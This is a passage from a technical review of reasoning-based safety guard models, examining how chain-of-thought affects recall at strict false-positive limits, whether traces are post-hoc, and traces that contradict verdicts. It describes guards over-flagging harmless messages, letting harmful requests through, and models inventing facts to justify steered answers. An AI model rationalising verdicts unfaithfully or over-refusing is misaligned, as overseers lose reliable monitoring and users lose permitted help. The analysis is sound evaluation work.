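| Qwen 7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

Reasoning raised accuracy for seven of the nine models, though by less than a point for three of them. It lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 2 to 26 points, with the largest drop in the trained guard.

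Here is what the trained guard's averages would mean for 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe messages:

| Setting | False alarms | Unsafe messages caught | Unsafe messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, default threshold | 153 | 77 | 23 |
| Reasoning on, 5% FPR | 50 | 46 | 54 |
| Reasoning off, 5% FPR | 50 | 63 | 37 |
| Reasoning on, 1% FPR | 10 | 14 | 86 |
| Reasoning off, 1% FPR | 10 | 40 | 60 |

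At the default threshold, the reasoning guard catches most unsafe messages, but two-thirds of its flags are false. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches 14 unsafe messages, while the same guard without reasoning catches 40. At that rate, the guard does better without reasoning on all nine test sets. At 5%, it does better with reasoning on two of them, Aegis and the WildGuardTest responses.

Na found a similar gap with LeanGuard, a small label-only encoder. At 1% FPR, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and a reasoning guard's was 10.1%. The two guards have different architectures, so Apple's comparison is better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. Label-only guards can also do badly at this FPR. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, reports that the original Llama Guard's recall at 1% FPR on public benchmarks averages 32.1% on prompts and 18.4% on responses.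 One version of Aegis-Guard averages 22.9% and 6.1%.

### How accuracy can rise while recall falls

The trained guard was more accurate with reasoning, but it was better at ranking unsafe messages above safe ones without it. AUROC, the usual measure of this ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The guard's AUROC was 0.855 with reasoning and 0.884 without.

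Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on how the guard ranks examples, and 0.5 can be a poor threshold. On OpenAI Moderation, the trained guard's accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without. But if the threshold is set to give a 5% false positive rate, the published recall figures imply an accuracy of about 83% with reasoning and 89% without. So reasoning appeared better on that test set because the threshold was unsuitable for the guard without reasoning, which an operator could have fixed using some labelled examples.

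This doesn't explain the gain on the WildGuardTest responses, where reasoning raised accuracy from 65.4% to 75.1%. None of the stricter thresholds in the paper closes that gap.

### Scores pushed towards 0 and 1

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to polarisation. When the trained guard reasoned, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for messages it got wrong. Without reasoning, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to be in that range.

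In the example with 1,000 safe messages, the threshold has to cut the false alarms from 153 to 10. This also removes most of the real catches, because with reasoning on, both groups have scores crowded near 1. If the order within the flagged group were random, the catches would fall from 77 to about 5. The guard caught 14, so the order held a little information about which flagged messages were harmful.

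This must happen because the trace leaves safe and unsafe messages badly ordered among the highest scores. Extreme scores alone can't cause it. As Na points out, stretching a guard's scores without changing their order doesn't change its recall at a fixed FPR. If scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 became 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, a higher threshold would give the same decisions.

On XSTest, the trained guard with reasoning on ranked responses worse than chance near the top of its scores. The published rates imply that this set has 78 unsafe responses and about 370 safe ones. With reasoning on, the guard caught 76 of the 78 at the default threshold, but only 2 when it was allowed 18 false alarms (5%). So at least 18 safe responses scored as high as all but two of the unsafe ones. With reasoning off, the guard caught 61 of the 78 while flagging no more than three safe responses. Rounding may partly explain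 the poor result with reasoning on. If many scores round to the same value, the threshold has to flag all of those responses or none, and the paper doesn't report how many scores tie.

Crowded scores also make a threshold hard to set in practice. Chegini and colleagues could set each threshold using the test set's correct labels, but an operator has to use earlier messages. If most flagged messages score above 0.99, a tiny error in the threshold could greatly change the number of false alarms.

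### Following the score along a trace

To see where the extreme scores come from, Chegini and colleagues cut traces off after each token and read the score at that point. One example, from the Llama 8B model without guard training, involves a safe request for a one-minute YouTube video script about making money with AI tools.

| Point in the trace | Score for "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Before the first word | 9% |
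| While describing a creative project that uses AI tools | 0% |
| While remarking that the request lacks context | up to 91% |
| At the start of the next sentence | 10% |
| After suggesting that some people may be vulnerable to scams | 99% |

The score stayed near 99% to the end, and the model wrongly flagged the request. In another example, the message says it is not possible to disclose Donald Trump's home address. The score climbs from 0% to 99% as the model claims in its trace that the message reveals sensitive information about a public figure. The message reveals no such information, so the trace fails on grounding.

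These examples are also evidence that verdicts can depend on the trace. Cutting the reasoning off before the false claim about the address would have left the verdict at "safe". This is the same kind of test as Lanham and colleagues' truncation experiment, but on a few hand-picked mistakes by a general model.

Chegini and colleagues then averaged the scores along the traces of many false positives. The average rose steadily for each model, including the trained guard, and they concluded that reasoning "systematically inflates confidence in errors". The averages can't support that conclusion, because they include only safe messages whose scores ended above 0.5. Any message that started below 0.5 had to rise to be included, and messages whose scores fell below 0.5 were left out.

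The paper's counts show how many were left out. Without reasoning, the untrained Llama 8B flagged 1,095 of 8,474 safe messages. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms. A fairer test would average the scores for all safe messages, or for all messages with the same starting score.

Reasoning mostly moved the model's verdicts towards "safe", whether or not that was right. It led the model to miss 998 unsafe messages that it had caught without reasoning, and to catch only 45 that it had missed. The model's overall accuracy fell by about two points, although Chegini and colleagues present these counts as an illustration of how reasoning improves accuracy.

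### A score that measures agreement with the trace

A simpler reason to expect extreme scores after a trace is that the trace can already state the verdict. If it ends with "this message promotes fraud, so it is unsafe", the label that follows is almost certain to be "unsafe", however doubtful the case was at the start. The score is then P(y | x, r), which mostly measures how likely the label is to agree with this trace. The model's uncertainty about the message showed up earlier, in the range of traces it could have written.

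GuardReasoner's training data should strengthen this effect, because its traces nearly always agree with the labels that follow. The results fit that explanation. Before guard training, reasoning lowered Llama 8B's recall at 1% FPR from 31.8% to 29.5%. Training raised recall without reasoning to 40.0% and cut recall with reasoning to 13.8%. Training apparently taught the model something useful about which messages are unsafe, but the score after a trace did not reflect it.

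Label-conditioned traces can't be the whole explanation. QwQ-32B had no guard training at all, and reasoning still cut its recall from 31.7% to 8.1%.

### Stated confidence and changes to the prompt

An operator could instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B and compared the stated number with the token score from the same prompt. These are the average recalls at 1% FPR:

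| Source of the score | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Chegini and colleagues' conclusion that token scores are much better than stated confidence under strict false-alarm limits holds only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the difference is just 1.3 points, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine test sets. Stated confidence did especially badly on BeaverTails, HarmBench and SafeRLHF, where its recall was zero with reasoning on and off. Ties are a likely cause, because if a model gives "95" to hundreds of messages, no threshold can separate them.

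The prompt strongly affected recall with reasoning. QwQ-32B's token scores gave 8.1% recall with reasoning in the main experiment and 16.8% when the prompt also asked for a confidence number, while recall without reasoning barely changed. On BeaverTails, Qwen 32B's recall with reasoning was 8.9% when the labels were "Safe" and "Unsafe", but Chegini and colleagues later got 19.7% with both labels in capitals. Recall without reasoning stayed between 29% and 31%. Recall was still lower with reasoning under every spelling of the labels, but the size of the gap depended on details unrelated to safety.

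Chegini and colleagues improved recall with reasoning by telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a given percentage certain, trying values from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Recall was still generally higher without reasoning.

When Llama 8B listed reasons on both sides before giving a verdict, much as ARBITER does, its recall on Aegis at 1% FPR rose from 15.9% to about 21%, still below the 44.0% it reached without reasoning. One-sided traces are therefore probably not the main problem. A trace that weighs both sides still has to end with a conclusion, and the score comes after it.

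### Averaging the two modes

The most successful remedy was to average the scores with and without reasoning. For the five ordinary chat models on the safety tests, Chegini and colleagues report that the averaged score's recall at 1% FPR was within about 3 points of the no-reasoning score's, and that its accuracy matched or came within a point of the better of the two modes. They don't report an average for the guard they trained, which had the most to gain.

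The average did better on a different task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. On this task, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without it and 58.0% with the average. Reasoning alone can also help. On one set of COVID-19 questions, it raised recall from 26.6% to 70.6%, and the average reached 79.2%. At the default threshold, the reasoning model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers in that set, so the threshold hardly had to change to reach 1%. Recall seems to suffer most when the operator's limit is far below the reasoning model's default false-positive rate.

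Averaging works because trace scores close to 0 or 1 split the messages into two groups, and the no-reasoning score ranks the messages within each group. Suppose two messages both score 0.99 after a trace, but 0.9 and 0.4 without one. Their averages are about 0.95 and 0.70, so a strict threshold can separate them.

If the threshold on the average is 0.9, a message that scores below 0.8 without reasoning can't be flagged, even if its trace score is 1. An operator could therefore save time by scoring messages without reasoning first and generating traces only for those that score above 0.8.

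### Averaging over several traces

If a trace hides the model's uncertainty, sampling several traces might recover it. The probability that the guard calls a message unsafe, across all the traces it could write, is:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(unsafe | x, r)

where the sum runs over every possible trace r. Apple's reasoning score uses only one of these traces. Sampling ten and averaging their scores would estimate the whole sum. A borderline message might get six traces that end near 1 and four that end near 0, for an average of about 0.6. A clearly unsafe message would get ten near 1. A single trace could easily have scored both messages at 0.99.

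No one seems to have tried this on a safety guard at a strict FPR, or to have published a direct reply to Apple's study. The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares two measures of confidence, the probability of an answer and how often repeated samples agree on it. Reasoning usually made the probability a worse guide to whether the answer was right, but it made agreement a better one in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset where the paper could compare results with and without reasoning. This is encouraging, but the paper measures calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy on average, and a well-calibrated score can still rank the top few messages badly.

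*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found useful information in the probabilities that models assign to grades when they judge other models' answers. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases. With this averaging, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, possibly because reasoning concentrates the probability on one grade. However, these averages are over grades after at most one trace, not over several traces.

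Sampling more traces would help only if they disagree. Na resampled a reasoning guard's traces and found that the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of messages. If most false alarms are this stable, sampling ten traces will repeat the same mistakes and use ten times the compute. But a strict threshold depends on a small number of safe messages, so even a little disagreement could help if it is concentrated among those messages.

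### Mislabelled messages at a strict limit

Errors in a benchmark's labels matter far more at 1% FPR than for F1. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 "safe" messages are really unsafe. A perfect guard would score them as high as the 100 correctly labelled unsafe messages. But at 1% FPR it could flag only 10 of the 20, so the threshold would fall about halfway through the unsafe messages, and measured recall would be about 50%. With 50 mislabelled messages, it would be about 20%. Some test sets are also very small. Aegis appears to have only about 130 safe messages, so a 1% limit allows one false alarm, and two mislabelled messages could decide the result.

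Errors on this scale are plausible. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that three people labelled each item in WildGuardTest, which supplied two of Apple's nine test sets. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's, was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was. The researchers took the majority label for each item, then checked by hand the items where a GPT-4 classifier gave a different label. This should have removed some errors, but many of the items are evidently hard to label.

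Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, looked for such errors directly. In their system, one model argues that a chatbot's reply is unsafe, another defends it, and a third judges the debate, using passages from a written policy. They examined cases where the system disagreed with human labels, and found that people had labelled some replies "safe" that broke the policy. One recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, and another agreed to help write fake news that causes panic. Both examples come from a dataset that Apple didn't use, but Suleymanov and colleagues report similar cases in HarmBench, where Apple's guard had zero recall with reasoning.

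The audit shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are, because Suleymanov and colleagues give no error rate and started from cases where their own system disagreed with the label. The annotators may also have been applying different rules. The diabetes reply is clearly unsafe under a rule against false medical claims, but an annotator looking for violence or crime could reasonably label it safe.

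Label errors make the absolute recall figures hard to trust, but they explain the gap between the two modes less convincingly, because both were scored against the same labels. They could widen the gap if reasoning helped the guard catch unsafe messages mislabelled as safe, since each catch would count as a false alarm. That seems unlikely on XSTest, because about 18 of the 370 "safe" responses would have to be unsafe, and the guard without reasoning would have to rank most of those 18 low while still catching 61 of the 78 responses labelled unsafe. People could settle the question by rechecking the top-scoring "safe" messages from both modes without seeing the traces. At a 1% false-alarm limit, that is at most a few dozen messages for most test sets.

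## LeanGuard: removing the reasoning and keeping everything else

In June 2026, Na made the most direct case so far that a reasoning guard's trace is post-hoc, meaning that the guard's verdict is usually fixed before it starts to write. Na trained the same base model on the same examples with and without traces and found no difference in accuracy. The accuracy result holds up well, but the claim about the trace is much weaker because Na never changed a trace's content to see whether the verdict would follow.

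### The same-base comparison

Na trained two copies of a model on GuardReasoner's examples, one to output the trace and then the labels, and the other to output only the labels. Both copies had the same optimiser and schedule (one pass through the data). Na repeated every run with three random seeds and scored the results by average F1 across 13 benchmarks, as Liu and colleagues had done for GuardReasoner.

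| Base model | Parameters | With traces | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

For Llama, the traces made no detectable difference. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4 points, so with three seeds per version, Na could have missed a true difference of up to about a point. The result therefore rules out a gain near the 9 points that Liu and colleagues' ablations seemed to show for a model of this size, but not the 0.9 points that Sreedhar and colleagues found on standard safety tests.

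It also strengthens the suspicion that Liu and colleagues' label-only baseline was faulty. The two studies report similar scores for the 1B model with traces (81.0 and 81.35), but their scores for the label-only model differ by 9 points (72.3 and 81.42).

T5-base, an older and smaller model, did 7 points worse with traces. Na suggests that exposure bias is the cause. During training, the model always predicts the verdict after a correct trace, but in use it predicts the verdict after its own trace, which may contain mistakes. Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence. But if this explanation is right, it counts against the post-hoc argument, because mistakes in a trace can lower accuracy only if the verdict depends on the trace.

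Na concludes that the finding holds at both 1.24 and 3 billion parameters. The evidence at 3 billion is a comparison between GuardReasoner 3B, which scored 82.50, and the ModernBERT encoder, but the two use different base models. Na reports no label-only version of GuardReasoner 3B, so the controlled result for Llama covers only the 1.24-billion-parameter size.

Na named the encoder LeanGuard. It has three output layers, one each for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. It matched or beat GuardReasoner 1B on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. LeanGuard's base model, ModernBERT, is newer than GuardReasoner 1B's, Llama-3.2-1B, which may have helped, so Na claims only that a small classifier is sufficient for these benchmarks.

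### Cost and noisy labels

Na estimates the saving in computation by counting passes through the network. If a trace has T tokens, then:

cost of reasoning guard / cost of encoder ≳ (T + 1) × (parameters in guard / parameters in encoder)

With 100 tokens and the two model sizes above, this gives 101 × 1.24 / 0.395, or about 317. Na more cautiously puts the saving at roughly 100 times. The formula overstates the computation needed for reasoning because it treats each new token as a full pass over the message, whereas real systems store and reuse most of the earlier computation. Na's follow-up on images and text, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, acknowledges this. Its reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens per verdict, so counting passes would predict a ratio of at least 239, but the measured ratio was 150.

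Na also tested how errors in its training labels affect LeanGuard. Flipping 30% of the labels at random lowered its F1 from 83.04 to 80.56, or about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped. A label-only T5 lost about 1.55 points per 10%. Both models are label-only, and Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so the experiment can't show which kind of guard is more robust. Na nevertheless presents the result as evidence that a heavier reasoning guard isn't the more robust choice.

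### The post-hoc argument

Na begins with a point about information. The guard writes its trace from the message alone, so the trace can't contain anything about the correct label that wasn't already in the message. Na admits that this is true almost by definition and doesn't get very far. Long multiplication on paper adds no information to the two numbers either, but it makes the answer much easier to find. The argument therefore has to show that guards don't use their traces in this way, and it goes as follows:

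1. Given a message x, the guard has an implicit first verdict, y₀. This is the label it would give from x alone.
2. The guard writes a trace r that fits y₀, then outputs its final verdict y, the most likely label given both x and r.
3. The trace is "ε-self-consistent" if the final verdict matches the first one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Na expects ε to be small for GuardReasoner, because it learned from traces written to support a known label.
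4. If ε is small, the final verdict rarely differs from the first. The probability that the trace overturns a wrong first verdict is therefore at most ε.
5. Two measurements suggest that ε really is small. When Na sampled several traces for each message and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of messages. And when Na read the model's internal state at different points in the trace, the signs of a "harmful" verdict were as strong near the start as at the end.

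The conclusion is that the trace adds no information and corrects no errors, and that the guard takes about a hundred extra steps to justify a decision it has already made.

### The bound on 1,000 messages

Suppose a guard screens 1,000 messages and its first verdict is wrong on 200 of them. If ε is 0.0508, the trace changes at most 51 verdicts. In the best case, all 51 changes are corrections, which leaves 149 errors and raises the guard's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Five extra points would be a useful gain for most guards in this field, so even a trace that rarely changes the verdict could be well worth having.

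Na draws a stronger conclusion in a corollary about noisy labels, which is that at least a share 1 − ε of the wrong first verdicts survive. The two versions give very different results:

| | Most that ε allows | Na's corollary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first verdicts | 200 | 200 |
| Corrected by the trace | up to 51 | up to 10 |
| Still wrong | at least 149 | at least 190 |

The corollary doesn't follow from the definition, because ε limits the share of all messages whose verdict changes, and those changes could be concentrated among the messages that the guard first got wrong. The figure of 190 requires assuming that the trace changes at most 5% of the wrong verdicts. That is close to assuming that the trace doesn't correct mistakes, which is what Na set out to show.

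The equal F1 scores come from two separately trained models, so they don't show whether the guard trained with traces uses them. A trace that corrected 51 messages in 1,000 might be expected to make that guard more accurate than one trained without traces, but the two guards may have learned to reach equally accurate verdicts in different ways. The guard trained with traces may rely on them, and might do badly without them.

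Making a guard trained with traces answer without one shows how much the trace affects its verdicts. When Chegini and colleagues did this, the guard's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 76.9%, so removing the trace must have changed at least 3.7% of its verdicts. The true share is probably higher, because verdicts that became correct offset some that became wrong. In the same study, a Llama 8B with no guard training changed its verdict on 768 of 8,474 safe messages, or 9%, when it was allowed to reason.

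### What resampling can show

The 5.08% figure estimates ε only if resampling measures how often the final verdict differs from y₀, and that depends on what y₀ means.

If y₀ is the label the guard would give without a trace, as it must be for the argument to work, resampling can't reveal it, because every sampled verdict follows a trace. Verdicts can be just as stable under resampling when the trace reliably works out the answer as when it has no effect. For example, a guard might receive a bomb request encoded in Base64, decode it correctly in all ten sampled traces and answer "unsafe" every time. The verdict would never change, even though without a trace the guard would have had only the encoded text to judge.

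Na's formula defines y₀ slightly differently, as the most likely label under P(y | x). For a model that always writes a trace, this probability is an average over all the traces it could write, so y₀ is roughly the majority verdict over many traces. Resampling does measure how often a single verdict departs from that majority. But every verdict in the majority came after reasoning, so y₀ isn't the verdict from before reasoning that the conclusion requires.

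In the follow-up, Na states the idea behind the test: "If the chain drove the verdict, disturbing the chain should disturb the verdict." Na resampled the traces of GuardReasoner-VL five times per message. Two traces for the same message led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% of the time for images. But resampling hardly disturbs the trace, because the same guard writing about the same message will usually mention the same facts and apply the same rule.

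Na also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between trace length and whether the verdict was right, and describes a label-only guard as the extreme case, with a trace of zero length. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because none of the traces in the comparison was empty, and a guard may write longer traces for harder messages, which would hide any benefit of length.

The low rates are still useful to an operator. They show that a guard's verdict on a message is mostly repeatable and seldom changes with the ordinary variation among its traces.

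### Reading the verdict inside the model

Na's other measurement uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from a model's internal state. Na trained the probe on the state just before the verdict, then applied it to the states at an early and a middle token of the trace. The probe's confidence that the message was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early token and the end. Na concludes that the verdict "is fixed before the chain is written".

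However, even an early token comes after the guard has started writing the trace, and GuardReasoner learned from traces whose opening words could reveal the label. If the opening of the trace decided the verdict, one would expect a flat line from that token on.

A confidence of 0.67 is also surprisingly low just before the verdict. In Na's follow-up, 99.8% of the verdict scores from a similar guard were practically 0 or 1. The probe may be detecting something other than the verdict, such as the topic of the message, which stays the same throughout the trace. Na gives only these average confidences, and an average can stay flat while the confidences for individual messages rise and fall. In the hand-picked traces that Chegini and colleagues followed, the verdict score itself sometimes swung from near 0% to above 90%.

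Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed their probe better, at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. They used it to predict the model's eventual answer, testing five general models from the Gemma and Qwen families on four kinds of question with two possible answers. On three of the four, the probe's AUROC was usually above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

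Cox and colleagues could also often change the answer by pushing the model's internal state in the direction the probe had found. The model sometimes invented a fact to fit its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. They kept pushing while the model wrote its answer as well as its reasoning, so some of the effect may have been directly on the answer. Still, the results make Na's view of guards more plausible. Moderation is also a two-way decision on which reasoning often adds little accuracy, the kind of task where they found the clearest signs of an answer settled in advance.

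*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) provides the closest evidence from a safety task. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied four open reasoning models that had to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. A probe on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the token itself predicted almost nothing. When they cut each trace after its first fifth and sampled eight responses from that point, the responses mostly agreed with one another.

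So the last four-fifths of the reasoning rarely changed the decision. The experiment doesn't show whether the first fifth did, because it compares only responses that share the same opening. Turning reasoning off changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the text switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the final decision. The switches that did have an effect moved the decision in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time.

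A stable answer partway through a trace can also mislead. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, repeatedly asked models for their current answer during a trace and stopped the trace once the answers agreed. With a rule that saved 32% of the tokens, one in nine stops produced an answer the model would later have abandoned. The agreed answer was often a placeholder. Requiring agreement for longer reduced these premature stops to about 7%, but no further.

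### Settling early and still depending on the trace

Even if a probe proved that a guard leans towards "unsafe" before it generates its reasoning trace, a trace that supported "safe" could still change the final verdict. An early verdict therefore doesn't rule out a causal role for the trace.

Cox and colleagues saw both in the same models, which didn't need their reasoning but often followed it when it was wrong. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance, with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model, and the reasoning did little for accuracy on average. Across all tasks, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Yet when they replaced the reasoning on the anachronism task with an argument for the wrong answer, every model changed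 its answer more than half the time.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) found much the same in fact-checking, a task closer to moderation. It tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. The model received a claim with some evidence and had to produce a verdict (supported or refuted) and a short justification. Even when told to write the justification first, LLaDA reached its verdict within the first few steps and filled in most of the justification afterwards. By Na's reasoning, that would make the justification post-hoc.

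Devasier then tested whether the justification could affect the verdict. To get bad justifications, Devasier fixed the wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write the text around it. In 56% of cases the justification supported the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44% it supported the correct verdict. Devasier then removed the verdict, hid giveaway words such as "true" and "refuted", and had LLaDA fill in the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3% with these justifications and 97.1% with justifications written by people.

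In another test, Devasier stopped LLaDA from choosing a verdict until it had written a set share of the justification:

| Share of justification written first | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

LLaDA often favoured the right verdict early on but dropped it as its justification grew. Devasier concludes that the early verdict and the dependence on the justification are consistent. The model starts with a good guess, then writes something slightly wrong and bases its final verdict on that.

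Some of the damage probably comes from LLaDA defaulting to "refuted". With the bad justifications, it was right on 17.2% of the supported claims and 73.4% of the refuted ones, and these figures imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted. A model that always answered "refuted" would score about 71%, almost exactly what LLaDA scored after the longest delay. But the default can't explain all of the damage. To score 86.2% overall, LLaDA must normally be right on at least 81% of refuted claims. The bad justifications cut this to 73.4%, whereas defaulting to "refuted" would have raised it.

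The result comes from only one model, LLaDA, which is of an unusual kind and isn't a guard. Still, it shows that Na's conclusion doesn't follow even if Na is right about when the verdict forms. Reasoning guards also write the whole trace before the verdict, the order that harmed LLaDA the most.

### The missing experiment

Changing the content of a guard's trace would separate possibilities that resampling can't. Here is how three imaginary guards would respond to different tests:

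| How the guard works | Resample the trace | Remove the trace | Reverse a key fact in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides first and ignores the trace | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Decides first but defers to the trace | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict changes |
| Works out the verdict in the trace | Same verdict | Verdict often changes | Verdict changes |

For the message about the flatmate's locked bedroom, a tester would edit the trace to say that the flatmate agreed, delete the conclusion about rule 1 and ask for the verdict straight away. If the verdict depends on that clause, it should change from unsafe to safe.

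The tester also needs an edit that shouldn't matter, such as turning the laptop charger into a phone charger, to rule out the kind of disturbance effect that Mendi and Bent found. The test should include edits that ought to turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one, because a guard that flags anything odd would appear to follow its trace on those edits but not on edits that ought to turn an unsafe verdict into a safe one.

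*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) makes a similar point about general models. If damaging the reasoning makes an answer worse, the text matters, but this doesn't show that the model used the content of a particular step. The paper's test replaces a step with one that has different content, and counts only the cases where the model switches to the answer the new content implies. By this measure, it finds that the usual text-editing tests overstate how much models depend on their stated reasoning.

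It would also help to let the guard continue writing after the edit. It might write that the message doesn't mention the flatmate's agreement, correct the mistake and keep its verdict. That would be good reasoning, not evidence that the trace has no effect on the verdict. The test that Han and colleagues designed for general models can account for this, because it checks whether a model that abandons an inserted argument identifies the specific claim it is rejecting.

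Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a safety guard. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) studies a guard that doesn't write out its reasoning. It replaces the guard's internal states and measures the effect on the guard's confidence, so it doesn't test written reasoning.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, came closer while building training data. Their guard writes one sentence about what the user is trying to achieve, then gives a label. For each prompt, they sampled ten of these sentences, held each one fixed and had the guard produce its most likely label. They kept the sentences that led to a wrong label as examples of what to avoid. If two sentences about the same prompt led to different labels, the sentence must have caused the difference, because nothing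 else had changed. Ferrao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the guard wrote all of the sentences itself, so none was a targeted edit. But their setup had most of what the experiment needs, and running it on any open guard would take little compute.

### Where reasoning should help

Na acknowledges that the study tests only one way of building a reasoning guard, fine-tuning a model on written traces, and doesn't cover models that use tools or check their own work. Na also says the claim about post-hoc reasoning depends on the resampling and the probe, because the algebra alone proves very little.

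The benchmarks may also be too easy for reasoning to help, as Na acknowledges. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner 1B while reading at most 512 tokens of each conversation, and came within 0.6 points of it after training on a quarter of the data. Na found that a single line through LeanGuard's internal representation separates harmful from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.926, and takes this as a sign that the decision has no steps for a trace to work through. But LeanGuard produces that representation after processing the whole message, so the result supports only the weaker claim that one pass is enough for most of these messages.

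Na expects reasoning to help when a decision takes several steps, such as when a policy combines rules or requires the guard to look something up. Sreedhar and colleagues' results on unfamiliar policies partly fit this, since turning reasoning on raised one guard's CoSA score by 3.3 points. In the follow-up, Na adds prompts with ambiguous intent, because the reasoning guard had its clearest advantages on text with those prompts.

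Ferrao and colleagues picked 1,275 prompts of that kind, which were hard for a group of classifiers to label, and had people write the intent behind each one. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to output either the label alone or the intent followed by the label. On two other safety datasets, the average F1 was 66.8 with labels only and 75.0 with intents. This comparison also uses the same base model for both versions, and here the text before the label came with a gain of about 8 points.

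The difference from Na's result could have several causes. Ferrao and colleagues used harder prompts, and only about 1% as many, so the model had little to learn from the labels alone. The intents also came from people who had thought about each prompt, and the model may have learned things from them that it couldn't learn from labels. The guard might keep that benefit even if it stopped writing the intent, just as Sreedhar and colleagues' dual-mode guard kept its benefit when reasoning was turned off. Ferrao and colleagues didn't test this. Their result is a good reason to doubt that traces never improve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the guard uses the intent when it picks the label.

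In some cases the guard clearly didn't use its reasoning well. Ferrao and colleagues reviewed its mistakes on ToxicChat and found harmless messages that it had flagged despite describing their intent correctly, apparently because they contained alarming words. A version trained with reinforcement learning wrote nearly the same description for some of these messages but didn't flag them.

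## ConsisGuard: traces that say one thing and verdicts that say another

The guard that Ferrao and colleagues trained sometimes described a harmless intent correctly and then flagged the message anyway. In *ConsisGuard*, published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues study such contradictions and try to remove them through training. They divide the contradictions into two types, both failures of entailment.

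Under-enforcement means that the trace identifies something harmful but the verdict is "safe". Suppose a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account to find out where she lives. The guard writes, "The user wants to read someone else's email without permission and use it to track her down, which violates the privacy rule," but then outputs "safe", which lets the request through.

Over-enforcement is the reverse. For example, a user asks for the fastest way to blow up 200 balloons. The guard writes, "The user is inflating balloons for a party, and no rule applies," then outputs "unsafe".

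### Scoring consistency with a model judge

Wang and colleagues have a language model act as judge and give each output two scores. The grounding score, S_pg, rates how well the trace applies the policy to the message. The entailment score, S_de, rates from 1 to 10 how well the verdict follows from the trace. A weighted sum combines them into a score for "policy execution consistency":

S_pec = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

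An output counts as a contradiction if S_de falls below a threshold, which they chose using validation data.

Under its instructions, the judge gives 10 points only to reasoning that fully supports the verdict and includes all the key evidence, and 1 to 3 points to reasoning that contradicts the verdict. The trace about the ex-partner might therefore get 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment. With equal weights, its S_pec would be 6, the same as that of an output that was mediocre in both respects.

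This makes the averages hard to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter ConsisGuard averaged 9.39 on prompts. With equal weights and a 10-point scale for both scores, a flat contradiction can score at most 6.5, so an average of 9.39 is compatible with a contradiction rate anywhere from zero to 17%.

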